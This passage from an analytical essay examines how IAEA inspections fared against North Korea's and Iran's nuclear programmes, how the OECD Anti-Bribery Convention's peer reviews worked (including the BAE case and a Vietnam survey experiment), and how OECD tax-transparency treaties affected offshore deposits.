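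Some of these factors still leave room for judgement, especially how well a state has cooperated. But the old rules also had a serious drawback, since they sent inspectors to Japan and West Germany while Iraq was building Tarmiya. Foreign intelligence was essential to uncovering the Iraqi programme, so a rule against using it would have made inspections much less effective, even if they looked fairer. The critics' best remaining point is that the agency keeps its detailed evaluations of individual states confidential, so other members cannot check whether its staff apply the factors evenly.

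## North Korea and Iran: what happened after inspectors found breaches

Within months of their first visit to North Korea in 1992, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found that the country had made a false declaration. The agency has little power to end the breaches it finds, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

The agency's director general reports to its board of 35 governments. The board can tell a state to correct a breach, cut off technical aid, and refer the case to the United Nations Security Council. Only the Council can authorise force or impose sanctions that bind every country, and any of its five permanent members can veto either.

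### The waste at Yongbyon

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but had no safeguards agreement in force until April 1992. On 4 May it gave the IAEA an initial report on its nuclear material, and inspections began that month. It said it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, at its Yongbyon nuclear centre, and declared about 90 grams, far too little for a bomb.

Inspectors could check North Korea's declaration in the laboratory because the liquid waste from reprocessing keeps traces of plutonium. If the waste and the declared plutonium come from the same fuel, they contain the same mix of plutonium isotopes. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the two did not match, and this mismatch suggested that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared.

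Samples also showed when the plutonium was separated. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes almost all the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows the plutonium's age. About 5 percent of the plutonium-241 decays in the first year, and about 14 percent within three years. Particles from the equipment at Yongbyon had several different ages, so North Korea must have separated plutonium more than once.

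Inspectors could not tell from the samples how much plutonium was missing from the declaration. They needed to measure the rest of the waste, so they asked to visit two buildings that seemed to hold it. North Korea refused, saying that the buildings were military. In February 1993 the director general, Hans Blix, invoked the agency's power to demand a special inspection, which it had never used against a state's will. The board backed him after seeing American satellite photographs that suggested North Korea had tried to disguise one of the sites.

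North Korea responded on 12 March by giving notice that it would leave the treaty. The board found it in breach on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council, which adopted a resolution on 11 May by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, according to the United Nations. The resolution urged North Korea to admit the inspectors but threatened no penalty. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect. According to the anti-nuclear group WISE, Western governments then said that North Korea was still bound by the treaty, while North Korea said that it had left and was only holding off for the talks.

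The inspectors had disproved North Korea's declaration with a few samples and identified the two sites that could settle the matter, but nobody made North Korea open them.

### A freeze that lasted eight years

In spring 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor. Inspectors had wanted to set some aside, because measurements of rods from known positions would have shown how long the fuel had been in the reactor and whether an earlier load was missing. North Korea mixed the rods up, which destroyed most of that evidence.

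The United States prepared for sanctions and considered bombing Yongbyon. Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang, and his visit reopened negotiations. In October the two countries signed the Agreed Framework. According to NTI, North Korea agreed to freeze its reactors and reprocessing plant, eventually dismantle them, and let the agency monitor the freeze. In return it would get fuel oil and two modern reactors less suited to making bombs.

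The freeze at Yongbyon held for eight years. The agency monitored the stored fuel rods, and North Korea never finished two larger reactors that could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. But the deal postponed full inspections until much of the work on the replacement reactors it promised was complete, so inspectors still could not determine how much plutonium North Korea had produced before the freeze. They also had no right to search the rest of the country, and North Korea was buying equipment to enrich uranium.

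In October 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted to an enrichment programme. North Korea denied this. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. In December North Korea removed the seals and cameras at Yongbyon and expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the treaty at once, arguing that only one day of its 1993 notice period remained. By then the promised reactors, originally due in 2003, were years behind schedule.

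North Korea had announced what it was doing this time, so detection was not a problem. The board referred the case to the Security Council again in February 2003, but the Council took no action, mainly because China opposed it. North Korea reprocessed the stored rods and tested a bomb on 9 October 2006. The Council imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme only after that test, more than 13 years after the first referral. Inspectors worked at Yongbyon again from 2007 to 2009 under another deal but have not been back since.

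North Korea only had to open two buildings to inspectors, so it is hard to blame its non-compliance on a lack of capacity, which Chayes and Chayes consider the usual cause. Exposure without punishment achieved little in 1993, as Downs and his colleagues would expect. The only measure that restrained the programme for years was a deal that offered rewards.

### Iran from the first disclosures to the 2015 deal

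In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group in exile revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Keeping Natanz secret was not clearly a breach, because Iran was still under an old rule that required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. But in 2003 inspectors found that Iran had secretly imported uranium, tested centrifuges with it and separated a small amount of plutonium. In November the agency reported a pattern of concealment going back 18 years.

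The board did not refer the case then. Britain, France and Germany had just persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment, and Iran had agreed to apply the Additional Protocol voluntarily. Many governments did not want to endanger these commitments. The board did not formally find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, after Iran had restarted part of its programme. It reported the case to the Security Council in February 2006. The referral increased the pressure on Iran, but Iran responded by ending its use of the protocol, which left inspectors with less access.

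Between 2006 and 2010 the UN Security Council passed six resolutions on Iran, four of which imposed sanctions. Iran kept adding centrifuges during those years, and by 2013 it had installed about 19,000. The sanctions did not stop enrichment, though they hurt Iran's economy and probably helped bring it to serious negotiations.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal with six powers, Iran agreed not to enrich uranium above 3.67 percent or keep more than 300 kg of it, in exchange for relief from sanctions. It also resumed applying the Additional Protocol. Inspectors could track uranium from the mills onwards and monitor the workshops that made the main centrifuge parts, which ordinary safeguards do not cover. To run a secret enrichment plant, Iran would have had to divert both uranium and centrifuges without being seen. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, the deal allowed at most 24 days to settle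 the dispute.

The agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits on its programme, but the United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. President Trump objected that key limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles. Iran began exceeding the limits a year later. In February 2021 it ended the extra monitoring and stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and in April it began enriching uranium to 60 percent.

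Iran is the only member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons to have produced uranium enriched to 60 percent uranium-235, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. At 60 percent enrichment there is less than one, so most of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade has been done.

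### Why a gap in monitoring is hard to repair

After inspectors measure and seal a container of uranium, they do not have to measure it again at every visit. If the seal is unbroken and the camera recording is complete, the contents have not changed. The agency calls this record "continuity of knowledge". If the record is interrupted, inspectors can still measure what they find, but they cannot observe what happened during the gap.

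Centrifuges are the clearest case of what inspectors can no longer verify. After February 2021, Iran let some workshop cameras keep running but withheld the recordings, and in 2022 it had the agency's cameras removed. If inspectors returned now, they could count the centrifuges Iran showed them but could not tell whether it had made another thousand and moved them elsewhere. Purchase records for metal and carbon fibre would help, but Iran holds them. Before the 2025 war, the agency had told its board that it could not restore this lost knowledge.

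A stock of uranium is easier to check, since inspectors can weigh it again if they find it. The agency estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, and inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. If they now found only 400 kg, the missing 40.9 kg would contain about 25 kg of uranium-235, which the agency counts as enough for one bomb. Bombing could have burst some containers, or Iran could have moved them. Wreckage and samples might favour one explanation, but inspectors would probably have to rely on Iran's account for part of the answer. Even if they found all 440.9 kg, they would still need to find out whether Iran had enriched more since June 2025.

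Inspectors needed about two years to reconstruct South Africa's nuclear history, even with the government's help. Former officials who worked on Iran expect verification there to be a "heavy slog" (Furlong, *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'*, June 2026).

### A finding on Thursday, an attack on Friday

On 12 June 2025 the board again found Iran in non-compliance, over undeclared material and activities at several places. Inspectors had taken samples at some of these places in 2019 and 2020, while Iran was still applying the Additional Protocol, and found uranium particles that Iran never credibly explained. The board also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material to weapons.

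On the same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but that morning Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. A few days later, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said inspectors had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June, and by the end of the month the agency had withdrawn its inspectors.

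On 2 July an Iranian law suspending cooperation with the IAEA took effect. In September Iran signed an agreement with Grossi in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Britain, France and Germany brought back United Nations sanctions late that month. By November inspectors had returned to many of the sites that had not been bombed, Grossi told the agency's board (IAEA, 2025). When the board passed a further resolution on 20 November, Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

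Satellites gave the agency a partial view of the bombed sites. In February 2026 it told Iran that it had regularly seen vehicles near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. It asked for access, and Iran refused. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped.

An initial deal to end the war followed in June. American officials quoted in the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) said Iran would at least have to dilute its enriched uranium. Vice-President JD Vance then said Iran had agreed to invite inspectors back, according to Agence France-Presse's *Iran agrees to invite IAEA inspectors back, says US* (2026). Nine days later Iran's chief negotiator denied that inspectors would get into the bombed sites, according to *Reports of IAEA access to targeted nuclear sites 'false'*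 (2026) from Iran's state-run Press TV.

### What inspectors can see now

Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities. Since the February attacks, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station, which accounts for three of the 22. The table shows the situation in November 2026.

| Subject | Last access | What the agency knows |
|---|---|---|
| Bushehr power station | September 2026 | Inspectors can still check it |
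| Other sites the 2025 strikes missed | Before the February 2026 attacks | No current information from Iran |
| Enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow | June 2025 | Satellite images of damage and some activity, whose purpose it cannot confirm |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Never | Not even its exact location |
| Highly enriched uranium | June 2025 | An estimate of the stock before the strikes |
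| Centrifuge workshops | February 2021 | No current count of centrifuges |
| Undeclared sites | February 2021 | It cannot rule out hidden material or activity |

The IAEA is "increasingly concerned" about Iran's new enrichment plant (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnels at Isfahan. In the short run, Iran's uranium matters more than the plant. Inspectors should normally check such material every month (Stephanie Liechtenstein, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026), but they have not checked it for about a year and a half. Grossi has said that it could be enough for as many as ten bombs.

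At the board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran has told the agency that it cannot discuss inspections while President Trump threatens further attacks, but says it will resume them when conditions allow. The agency acknowledges that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, but maintains that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

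The IAEA board has been slow to use its power of referral. It must report a finding of non-compliance to the Security Council, but its resolution of 10 June 2026, adopted by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, still left the timing open. The Council is kept informed because Grossi sends it his reports on Iran too. He also asked for immediate access at a Council meeting in October, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

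### Did the inspectors fail, or the governments?

The agency had real weaknesses, most of which came from limits governments had set on where inspectors could go. It missed Iran's secret work for 18 years and learned of Natanz from exiles. It also did not discover North Korea's enrichment programme. In 2003 it described Iran's conduct as "failures" and "breaches" and avoided the term "non-compliance", which made it easier for the board to wait.

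Governments did worse than the inspectors. The Security Council knew about North Korea's breach in 1993 and its open withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but imposed no penalties either time. The United States abandoned the agreement that had given inspectors their best view of Iran's nuclear programme. Better inspection would not have changed these decisions. The Council's members disagreed about how to respond to North Korea, and some feared the consequences of pressure more than they feared the breach. China, for instance, had reason to worry about war or collapse on its border.

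Others see a partial success, because both programmes moved more slowly than they could have. The freeze at Yongbyon kept North Korea from making more plutonium there for eight years. Under the 2015 deal, Iran would have needed about a year to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months before. American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had halted its organised weapons work in 2003, mainly because of international pressure as its secret programme came to light. The American invasion of neighbouring Iraq in 2003 may also have contributed. In both countries, though, the restraint ended when the political deal behind it collapsed, which inspectors could not prevent.

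The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating, so their supporters can argue that force achieved what years of resolutions had not. But it is unclear what happened to the uranium. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the stock enriched to 60 percent probably survived. Inspectors knew its approximate size on 12 June 2025, but they now know much less about it.

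Using inspectors' findings to justify force may also make the next state less willing to admit inspectors. The declarations that help inspectors decide where to look can also help an attacker choose targets. On 27 February 2026 Cyprus Mail's *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan* (2026), a Reuters story, warned that Washington could use the agency's latest findings to support its case against Iran. The second round of attacks began the next day. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, says that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reverses cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran has also complained to the agency about an American reward of up to 20 million dollars for information on its nuclear programme, and has demanded that inspectors keep what they learn confidential.

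The timing does not prove that the findings caused the attacks. Israel had prepared the first one for months and would probably have gone ahead without the board's vote. Iran also has reasons to prefer this explanation, since it had cut back the agency's access in 2006 and 2021, before anyone bombed its plants. North Korea refused inspections in 1993 without having been attacked. But the bombing has given Iran a much stronger argument for keeping inspectors out, and other governments will have noticed that North Korea, which left the treaty and built nuclear weapons, has not been attacked.

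In September 2026, some Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill to follow North Korea out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). A member can withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Iran's safeguards agreement lasts only as long as its membership, so after withdrawal Iran would no longer have to admit inspectors under that agreement, even at Bushehr.

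## The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention: many laws, few prosecutions

In the nuclear cases, governments themselves broke the rules, whereas the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention deals with bribery by companies. Each government promises to catch companies of its own that pay bribes, so reviewers have to find out whether it is willing to prosecute firms that employ its voters and pay its taxes.

A company commits foreign bribery when it offers or gives money or some other advantage to an official of another country to win or keep business. For example, a builder might pay a minister's cousin to get a road contract. Most countries had long outlawed bribery of their own officials, but the United States was the first to make it a crime to bribe another country's officials, in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977. In the 1990s, some European countries still let companies deduct such bribes from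 their taxable income.

American exporters complained that they lost contracts because of the law. If an American and a French builder bid for the same road and only the American risks prison for paying a bribe, the French builder can win the contract by paying one. Jensen and Malesky (2017), in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, describe this as a collective action problem. Bribery raises costs for investors as a group, but any one firm can gain from it, so a government that acts alone puts its firms at a disadvantage. In 1988 Congress told the president to negotiate a common rule with the other OECD members. The members agreed on the Convention in 1997, and it came into force in February 1999.

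Governments that joined the treaty still have reasons to go easy on their exporters. Prosecuting a company may lose it contracts and offend the foreign government whose officials took the bribe. Many of the victims, such as taxpayers who overpay for a road, live abroad and cannot vote in the prosecuting country. The cases are also slow and expensive, since much of the evidence is in other countries. The drafters anticipated the economic and diplomatic pressure. The campaign group Transparency International points to Article 5, under which investigations and prosecutions "shall not be influenced by considerations of national economic interest" or by the possible effect on relations with another state.

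### From reading laws to asking for cases

The OECD's Working Group on Bribery, in which officials from all 46 parties sit, reviews each country in successive phases.

| Phase | Began | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Late 1990s | Do the country's laws match the Convention? |
| 2 | Early 2000s | Does the country apply those laws correctly? |
| 3 | 2010 | Does it investigate and punish foreign bribery? |
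| 4 | 2016 | Has it fixed its own known weaknesses, and what has enforcement achieved? |

According to Jensen and Malesky, the first two phases dealt mostly with legal texts and posed little threat to companies. In Phase 3, the reports began to discuss how governments had handled cases against particular firms. Reviewers found, for example, that Australia's federal police had received 28 referrals about foreign bribery, only one of which had led to a prosecution.

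In Phase 4 a country answers a questionnaire, and examiners from other parties visit it for two to four days. They also hear from companies, campaigners and academics. The examiners and the OECD's staff draft a report, which the Working Group debates in three readings. The group adopts reports by "consensus minus one", so the country under review can add its views but cannot block the findings. The rule is slightly weaker than FATF's, because one ally of the reviewed country could in principle block a report. In practice the reports are often harsh, and the OECD publishes all of them.

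Two years later the country reports back, and the group marks each recommendation as implemented, partially implemented or not implemented. By late 2025 Italy had implemented 18 recommendations fully, 7 partially and 23 not at all, according to the National Law Review's *Italy's Failure to Uphold Anti-Bribery Convention Exposed by OECD Report* (2025).

If a country keeps falling short, the group can review it again with a second visit, known as a "bis" evaluation. The Phase 4 guide, OECD (2023), lists 11 further measures, which the group may use in any order. It can require a progress report at every meeting, write to the responsible minister, or send its chair and several national delegates on a high-level mission to meet ministers. It can also warn publicly that business partners may need to check the country's companies more closely. That warning would work much like the grey list, since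 private firms would apply the penalty.

The group cannot fine a country or order a prosecution. Drago Kos, a former chair, said that "we cannot literally force them to do anything" and that the procedure depends on how much a country cares about its image.

### What the enforcement figures show

By the end of 2024, the parties had convicted or sanctioned at least 752 individuals and 315 companies for foreign bribery in criminal proceedings, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights* (2026). They had imposed another 201 sanctions through civil and administrative proceedings. But 16 of the 46 parties had never reported any sanction, 25 years after the Convention came into force.

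Criminal sanctions against individuals have also slowed, from about 30 a year between 1999 and 2021 to about 22 a year from 2022 to 2024. Most of the growth since 2021 came from cases against companies, which the OECD attributes partly to settlements that avoid a trial. The number of open investigations stayed about the same, while more cases moved to formal proceedings.

Belgium improved its anti-bribery law much more than its enforcement. After its 2013 review it gave prosecutors more time to bring cases, made it easier to hold companies liable and protected whistleblowers. Over the same period its courts convicted five individuals, and no company faced a sanction, according to Belga's *OECD*, a news agency report on the next review.

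Unlike the OECD's totals, Transparency International's ranking accounts for a country's size by comparing enforcement with exports. According to Counterview (2020), a country earns points for the investigations it starts, the cases it opens and the cases it concludes with sanctions over four years, with more points for later stages and for major cases. The number of points needed to count as an "active" enforcer depends on the country's share of world exports. Global Trade Review's *Enforcement against cross-border bribery declines further, report finds* puts the threshold at 40 points for a country with 1 percent of exports and 80 for one with 2 percent.

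| Edition | Active enforcers | Their share of world exports |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | 27% |
| 2020 | 4 | 16.5% |
| 2022 | 2 | 11.8% |

Transparency International's *Exporting Corruption 2022* (2022) covered 47 exporters, including China, India, Hong Kong and Singapore, which are outside the Convention. It rated only the United States and Switzerland as active enforcers. Together they accounted for 11.8 percent of global exports, most of it from the United States. The ranking predates the US pause in enforcement in 2025.

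### Britain and the BAE investigation

The Working Group's best-known confrontation was with Britain. In 2004 the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major economic crime, began investigating whether the arms maker BAE Systems had bribed Saudi officials over large aircraft deals. BAE denied it. As investigators sought access to Swiss bank records, Saudi Arabia threatened to stop cooperating with Britain on counterterrorism and to drop a new order for fighter jets.

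In December 2006 the Serious Fraud Office stopped the investigation. The attorney general told Parliament that the reason was national security and that commercial interests had played no part. This mattered because Article 5 rules out economic interest and foreign relations as reasons for dropping a case but does not mention security. The distinction was hard to apply because the danger to security came from the reaction of a foreign government. Campaigners challenged the decision and won in the High Court in April 2008, but in July the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled that the decision had been lawful.

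The Working Group had told Britain in 2005 to replace its old bribery laws, parts of which dated from 1889. In early 2007 it expressed serious concern about the end of the BAE investigation and ordered a repeat review. In an unusually blunt report in October 2008, it criticised Britain for still not having fixed its law, especially the rules that made it very hard to convict a company, and said that other firms and development banks might need to check British companies more carefully.

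Parliament passed the Bribery Act in April 2010, and it came into force in July 2011. The Act created a specific offence of bribing a foreign official. It also made a company liable if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless the company can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Prosecutors no longer had to prove that a senior director was involved.

Jensen and Malesky describe the Act as strongly motivated by Britain's commitments under the Convention. The timing supports this, since the government published a draft bill within six months of the repeat review, and the Act fixed the weakness that the reviewers had stressed most. But the Law Commission, the official body that proposes legal reforms, had recommended new bribery laws in 1998. The government had failed to pass a bill in 2003, and the commission was working on a new proposal while the reviewers were in London.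 Newspapers and campaigners had also kept the BAE case in public view. Britain would probably have replaced its law eventually, and the review's most likely effects were to speed this up and make the rules on companies stricter.

The review did not revive the investigation. American prosecutors had also been investigating BAE, and in 2010 the company pleaded guilty in the United States to making false statements about its compliance with anti-corruption rules and paid a $400 million fine. In Britain it admitted only to keeping poor accounting records for a sale to Tanzania, so neither conviction was for bribery.

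The new law has led to some large cases but not to steady enforcement. In October 2022 Britain fell out of the top group in Transparency International's ranking for the first time. Transparency International UK's *Report finds just two of world's 47 biggest exporters actively enforce* attributed this to a lack of major cases reaching court. The following month a London court ordered a subsidiary of the mining and trading company Glencore to pay about 280 million pounds over bribery in Africa.

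### Did the reviews reduce bribery in Vietnam?

Laws and convictions do not show whether companies pay fewer bribes. Jensen and Malesky used surveys of foreign firms in Vietnam, where companies from countries inside and outside the Convention compete. They tested whether firms paid fewer bribes after Phase 3 began in 2010, when reviewers started to focus on enforcement.

Asking firms directly about bribery would have given misleading results. The share of member-country firms that refused to answer a direct question about unofficial payments rose from about 26 to 33 percent after Phase 3 began. Firms that had paid bribes were probably the most likely to refuse, so bribery would have seemed to fall even if its actual level had not changed.

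The researchers therefore used a list experiment. They randomly divided the firms into two groups and asked each how many activities on a list it had engaged in to get its business licence. One group saw three innocent activities, such as hiring a local law firm. The other saw the same three plus a fourth, paying an informal charge to speed up the procedure. Firms gave only a total, so nobody could tell whether a particular firm had paid a bribe. The first group averaged 1.629 activities and the second 1.882. Because the groups were otherwise alike, the difference of 0.253 means about 25 percent of firms had paid.

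The researchers then compared firms that registered before 2010 with firms that registered later. The table shows their simplest model's estimate of the share of each group that paid bribes.

| Firm's home country | Registered before 2010 | Registered from 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party to the Convention | 30% | 23% | −7 points |
| Not a party | 22% | 27% | +5 points |

The change among member-country firms was thus 12 points better than among the others. The difference grew to 19 points when the researchers controlled for survey year, industry and firm characteristics. If bribery by member-country firms would otherwise have risen as it did among their competitors, the reviews had a large effect.

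Most of the 19-point estimate depends on that assumption. In the model with controls, bribery rose by about 14 points among firms from outside the Convention and fell by about 5 points among firms from member countries. The researchers had not expected the rise. Bribery may have been increasing generally as Vietnam's economy opened up, which would make the comparison fair. But officials who could no longer get as much from member-country firms may have demanded more from everyone else, or firms willing to bribe may have replaced those that stayed away. In either case, the Convention would have caused part of the rise, and the 19 points would overstate its benefit.

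Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021) formally modeled this second possibility, which they call "regulatory leakage". The Duke Center for International Development's description of that work says that bribery by firms from non-member countries rose enough to offset the fall among firms from member countries. In a summary for general readers, Jensen and Malesky conclude that the Convention reduced bribery by firms from its member countries, but they leave open its effect on bribery worldwide.

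The study also tested whether firms feared prosecution or only a bad reputation. Relative to outsiders, bribery fell by 22.5 points among firms whose home countries had recently investigated or punished someone, and by 14 points among firms whose home countries had not. In absolute terms, it fell by about 8 points in the first group and stayed level in the second. This fits the idea that bad publicity can stop bribery from growing but only enforcement reduces it. However, the gap between the two estimates is about the size of their standard errors, so the results do not establish that enforcement made the difference.

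The survey also covers only direct payments for a licence in one country, so a firm that paid through a consultant would not appear as a briber. Firms that had competed for government contracts answered a similar question, and about 19 percent of them had paid a commission. But that question covered only the previous year, so the answers cannot show what happened before Phase 3. Finally, the study dates the effect of the reviews to 2010 for all countries. Britain passed its Bribery Act that year, and the Act or other events around the same time could have affected some firms.

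Even so, this is unusually good evidence about a peer review, because it measures companies' behavior as well as governments' laws and prosecutions.

### Do few cases mean little bribery?

The Vietnamese survey makes it hard to accept, as a general explanation, that governments have no convictions because their companies do not bribe. Japanese and South Korean firms made up about three-quarters of the member-country investors, and Transparency International found almost no investigations or sanctions in either country during the Phase 3 period. Yet between a fifth and a third of member-country firms had paid for their licences. Many of these payments may have been small, and some countries' laws allow small payments to speed up routine services, so prosecutors could reasonably have ignored some of them. They had less reason to ignore commissions on government contracts.

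Foreign prosecutors have also found bribery that a company's own government had not punished. In October 2014 the Working Group complained that France had convicted no French company of foreign bribery since creating the offence in 2000. Two months later the French engineering firm Alstom pleaded guilty in the United States to a scheme involving bribes in several countries and agreed to pay $772 million.

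The reply is more plausible for a small country. Iceland has few exporters, so years without a case there prove little. Transparency International allows for this in its ranking, but it assumes that bribery is roughly proportional to exports. A country that sells cheese to its neighbours probably has fewer bribes to find than one that sells weapons and oil equipment to dictatorships, even if their exports are worth the same. A low score is therefore a good reason to ask how a country looks for bribery, because we can't infer anything about its companies from a lack of cases if nobody is looking. One question is whether its tax inspectors and embassies report suspicions to the police.

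### The United States pauses enforcement

On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in new investigations under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, with limited exceptions. The pause was to last 180 days, and the attorney general could extend it by another 180, according to the compliance software company Ethicontrol. Trump said that the law "sounds good on paper but in practicality, it's a disaster", according to The Independent's *Survey says democracies' anti-corruption efforts are slipping*. In 2012 he had called it a "horrible law" that put American companies at a huge disadvantage, according to Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End FCPA Update*.

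This complaint had led to the Convention. Other governments had responded by passing similar laws, but many rarely enforced them, so American companies could still say that their competitors faced less risk. The pause ended the pressure from the country that had enforced most and gave the others no new reason to enforce.

As with the company register, the statute stayed in place while the government changed how it applied the law. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Justice Department dropped about half of its open investigations under the Act, ended at least four settlement agreements with companies early and dismissed charges against two people just before their trial. In June 2025 the department issued guidelines that allowed enforcement to resume. Under these guidelines, prosecutors are to concentrate on serious misconduct and on cases that affect American economic and national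 security interests, and to avoid undue burdens on American companies abroad.

The guidelines are hard to reconcile with Article 5, because if a case ranks lower for not serving American economic interests, economic interest has influenced the decision. That remains true even if, as the department can argue, every prosecutor has to choose among cases and setting priorities is different from dropping a case to protect an exporter.

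Enforcement has not ended. In November 2025 a Guatemalan phone company agreed to pay more than $118 million to settle an American bribery case. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports that a former sales manager at the aircraft maintenance firm BizJet pleaded guilty that October. His case is a poor guide to current policy because his employer had settled in 2012 and he had been on the run for years. Nephew (2026) concludes in *A Year Later* that the pause, together with staff cuts, weakened American enforcement and leadership. He coordinated anti-corruption policy at the State Department under President Biden, so he is judging the reversal of work he helped do.

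Other countries have partly filled the gap. In March 2025 Britain, France and Switzerland set up a joint task force of prosecutors on international bribery. In October 2026 Australian and Brazilian authorities resolved long-running foreign bribery investigations. Britain was then also considering new incentives for people to report bribery. None of these countries can easily replace the United States, whose prosecutors have jurisdiction over many foreign companies that raise money or do business there.

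The Working Group has continued its reviews. In July 2026 it praised progress in Latvia and found significant shortcomings in Slovakia (Boguslawski, 2026, *OECD group's foreign bribery reports on Latvia, Slovakia highlight work to do*). Ukraine joined the group in December 2025, and Indonesia, Mauritius and Thailand asked to join the Convention, also in 2025. But when the OECD published its enforcement figures in January 2026, it referred to "political pressures on the rule of law" without mentioning the American pause.

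Companies still have reason to be careful. American prosecutors generally have five years to bring bribery charges, so the next administration could prosecute bribes that companies pay under this one.

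## OECD tax transparency: from information on request to automatic exchange

Neither party to a bribe reports it, but a bank always knows how much money is in an account and usually knows who owns it. The OECD has fought tax evasion mostly by trying to get that information from the bank to the owner's tax office.

Keeping money abroad is legal if the owner declares the income at home. If a French household saves with a French bank, the bank reports the income to the French tax authority, so the household can't hide it. Swiss banks did not report it, so the French authority had to rely on what the household declared. Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy*, cite an estimate that households kept about 8 percent of their financial wealth in tax havens, or roughly $6 trillion in 2008. Parrinello (2026), in *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency*, a review for the research group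 EU Tax Observatory, reports that owners failed to declare more than 90 percent of offshore wealth before the reforms.

### Twelve treaties

The OECD hosts the Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes, which it says now has 172 members. Some are territories, such as Jersey, that are not sovereign states. The Forum's first standard was exchange on request, under which a member must supply information about a taxpayer when another member's tax authority asks for it.

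The OECD had promoted treaties of this kind since the late 1990s, but most havens refused to sign them. In April 2009, during the financial crisis, the G20 group of large economies threatened sanctions. The OECD set a minimum of 12 treaties for each haven and listed 42 havens that fell short. Within five days every haven had promised to sign 12, and the G20 declared the era of bank secrecy over. Havens signed more than 300 treaties by the end of the year.

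The threat worked much faster than a decade of persuasion, as Downs and his colleagues would expect. But it targeted havens with too few treaties, and a haven could sign 12 without revealing much.

Under the French-Swiss treaty, France had to name a taxpayer and show that the information it wanted was "foreseeably relevant", which in practice required a documented suspicion. It could not ask for a list of its residents with Swiss accounts. A tax authority rarely has grounds to suspect someone whose account it doesn't know about. The United States made 894 requests under more than 80 treaties between 2006 and 2010, while a single Swiss bank admitted in 2008 to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

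Havens could also choose their treaty partners. Almost a third of the treaties they signed in 2009 were with other havens, which did not help the countries losing tax revenue. By mid-2011 they had about 1,000 of roughly 11,000 possible exchange links.

Peer reviewers checked whether the treaties met the standard, and by November 2011 they had approved 68 percent of the new ones. In the second round of reviews of exchange on request, 90 percent of the 129 fully assessed jurisdictions are compliant or largely compliant, according to Antigua News Room's *Antigua and Barbuda Rated ‘Largely Compliant’*. The reviews also cover practice, such as how well a country answers the requests it receives, but reviewers cannot count the requests that countries never made because they lacked the information to make them.

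### Where the deposits went

Defenders of the treaties argued that even a small risk of discovery might deter evaders. Johannesen and Zucman tested this with confidential banking data from the Bank for International Settlements. The data showed the quarterly deposits of each country's residents in each of 13 havens from late 2003 to mid-2011. They could therefore compare how French deposits in Switzerland changed after the French-Swiss treaty with how deposits changed between countries and havens that had no treaty.

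A treaty reduced the deposits it covered by about 11 percent. Some of that money belongs to companies that aren't evading tax, so if evaders held about half of it, their deposits fell by about 22 percent. That is a larger drop than many sceptics had predicted, but most of the evaders' money stayed where it was.

Most of the money that left seems to have gone to other havens. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. Guernsey signed 19 treaties that met the standard and lost 15 percent of its deposits, while Cyprus signed two and gained 60 percent. When a country signed one more treaty, its residents' deposits rose by 1.2 percent in each haven that still had no treaty with it.

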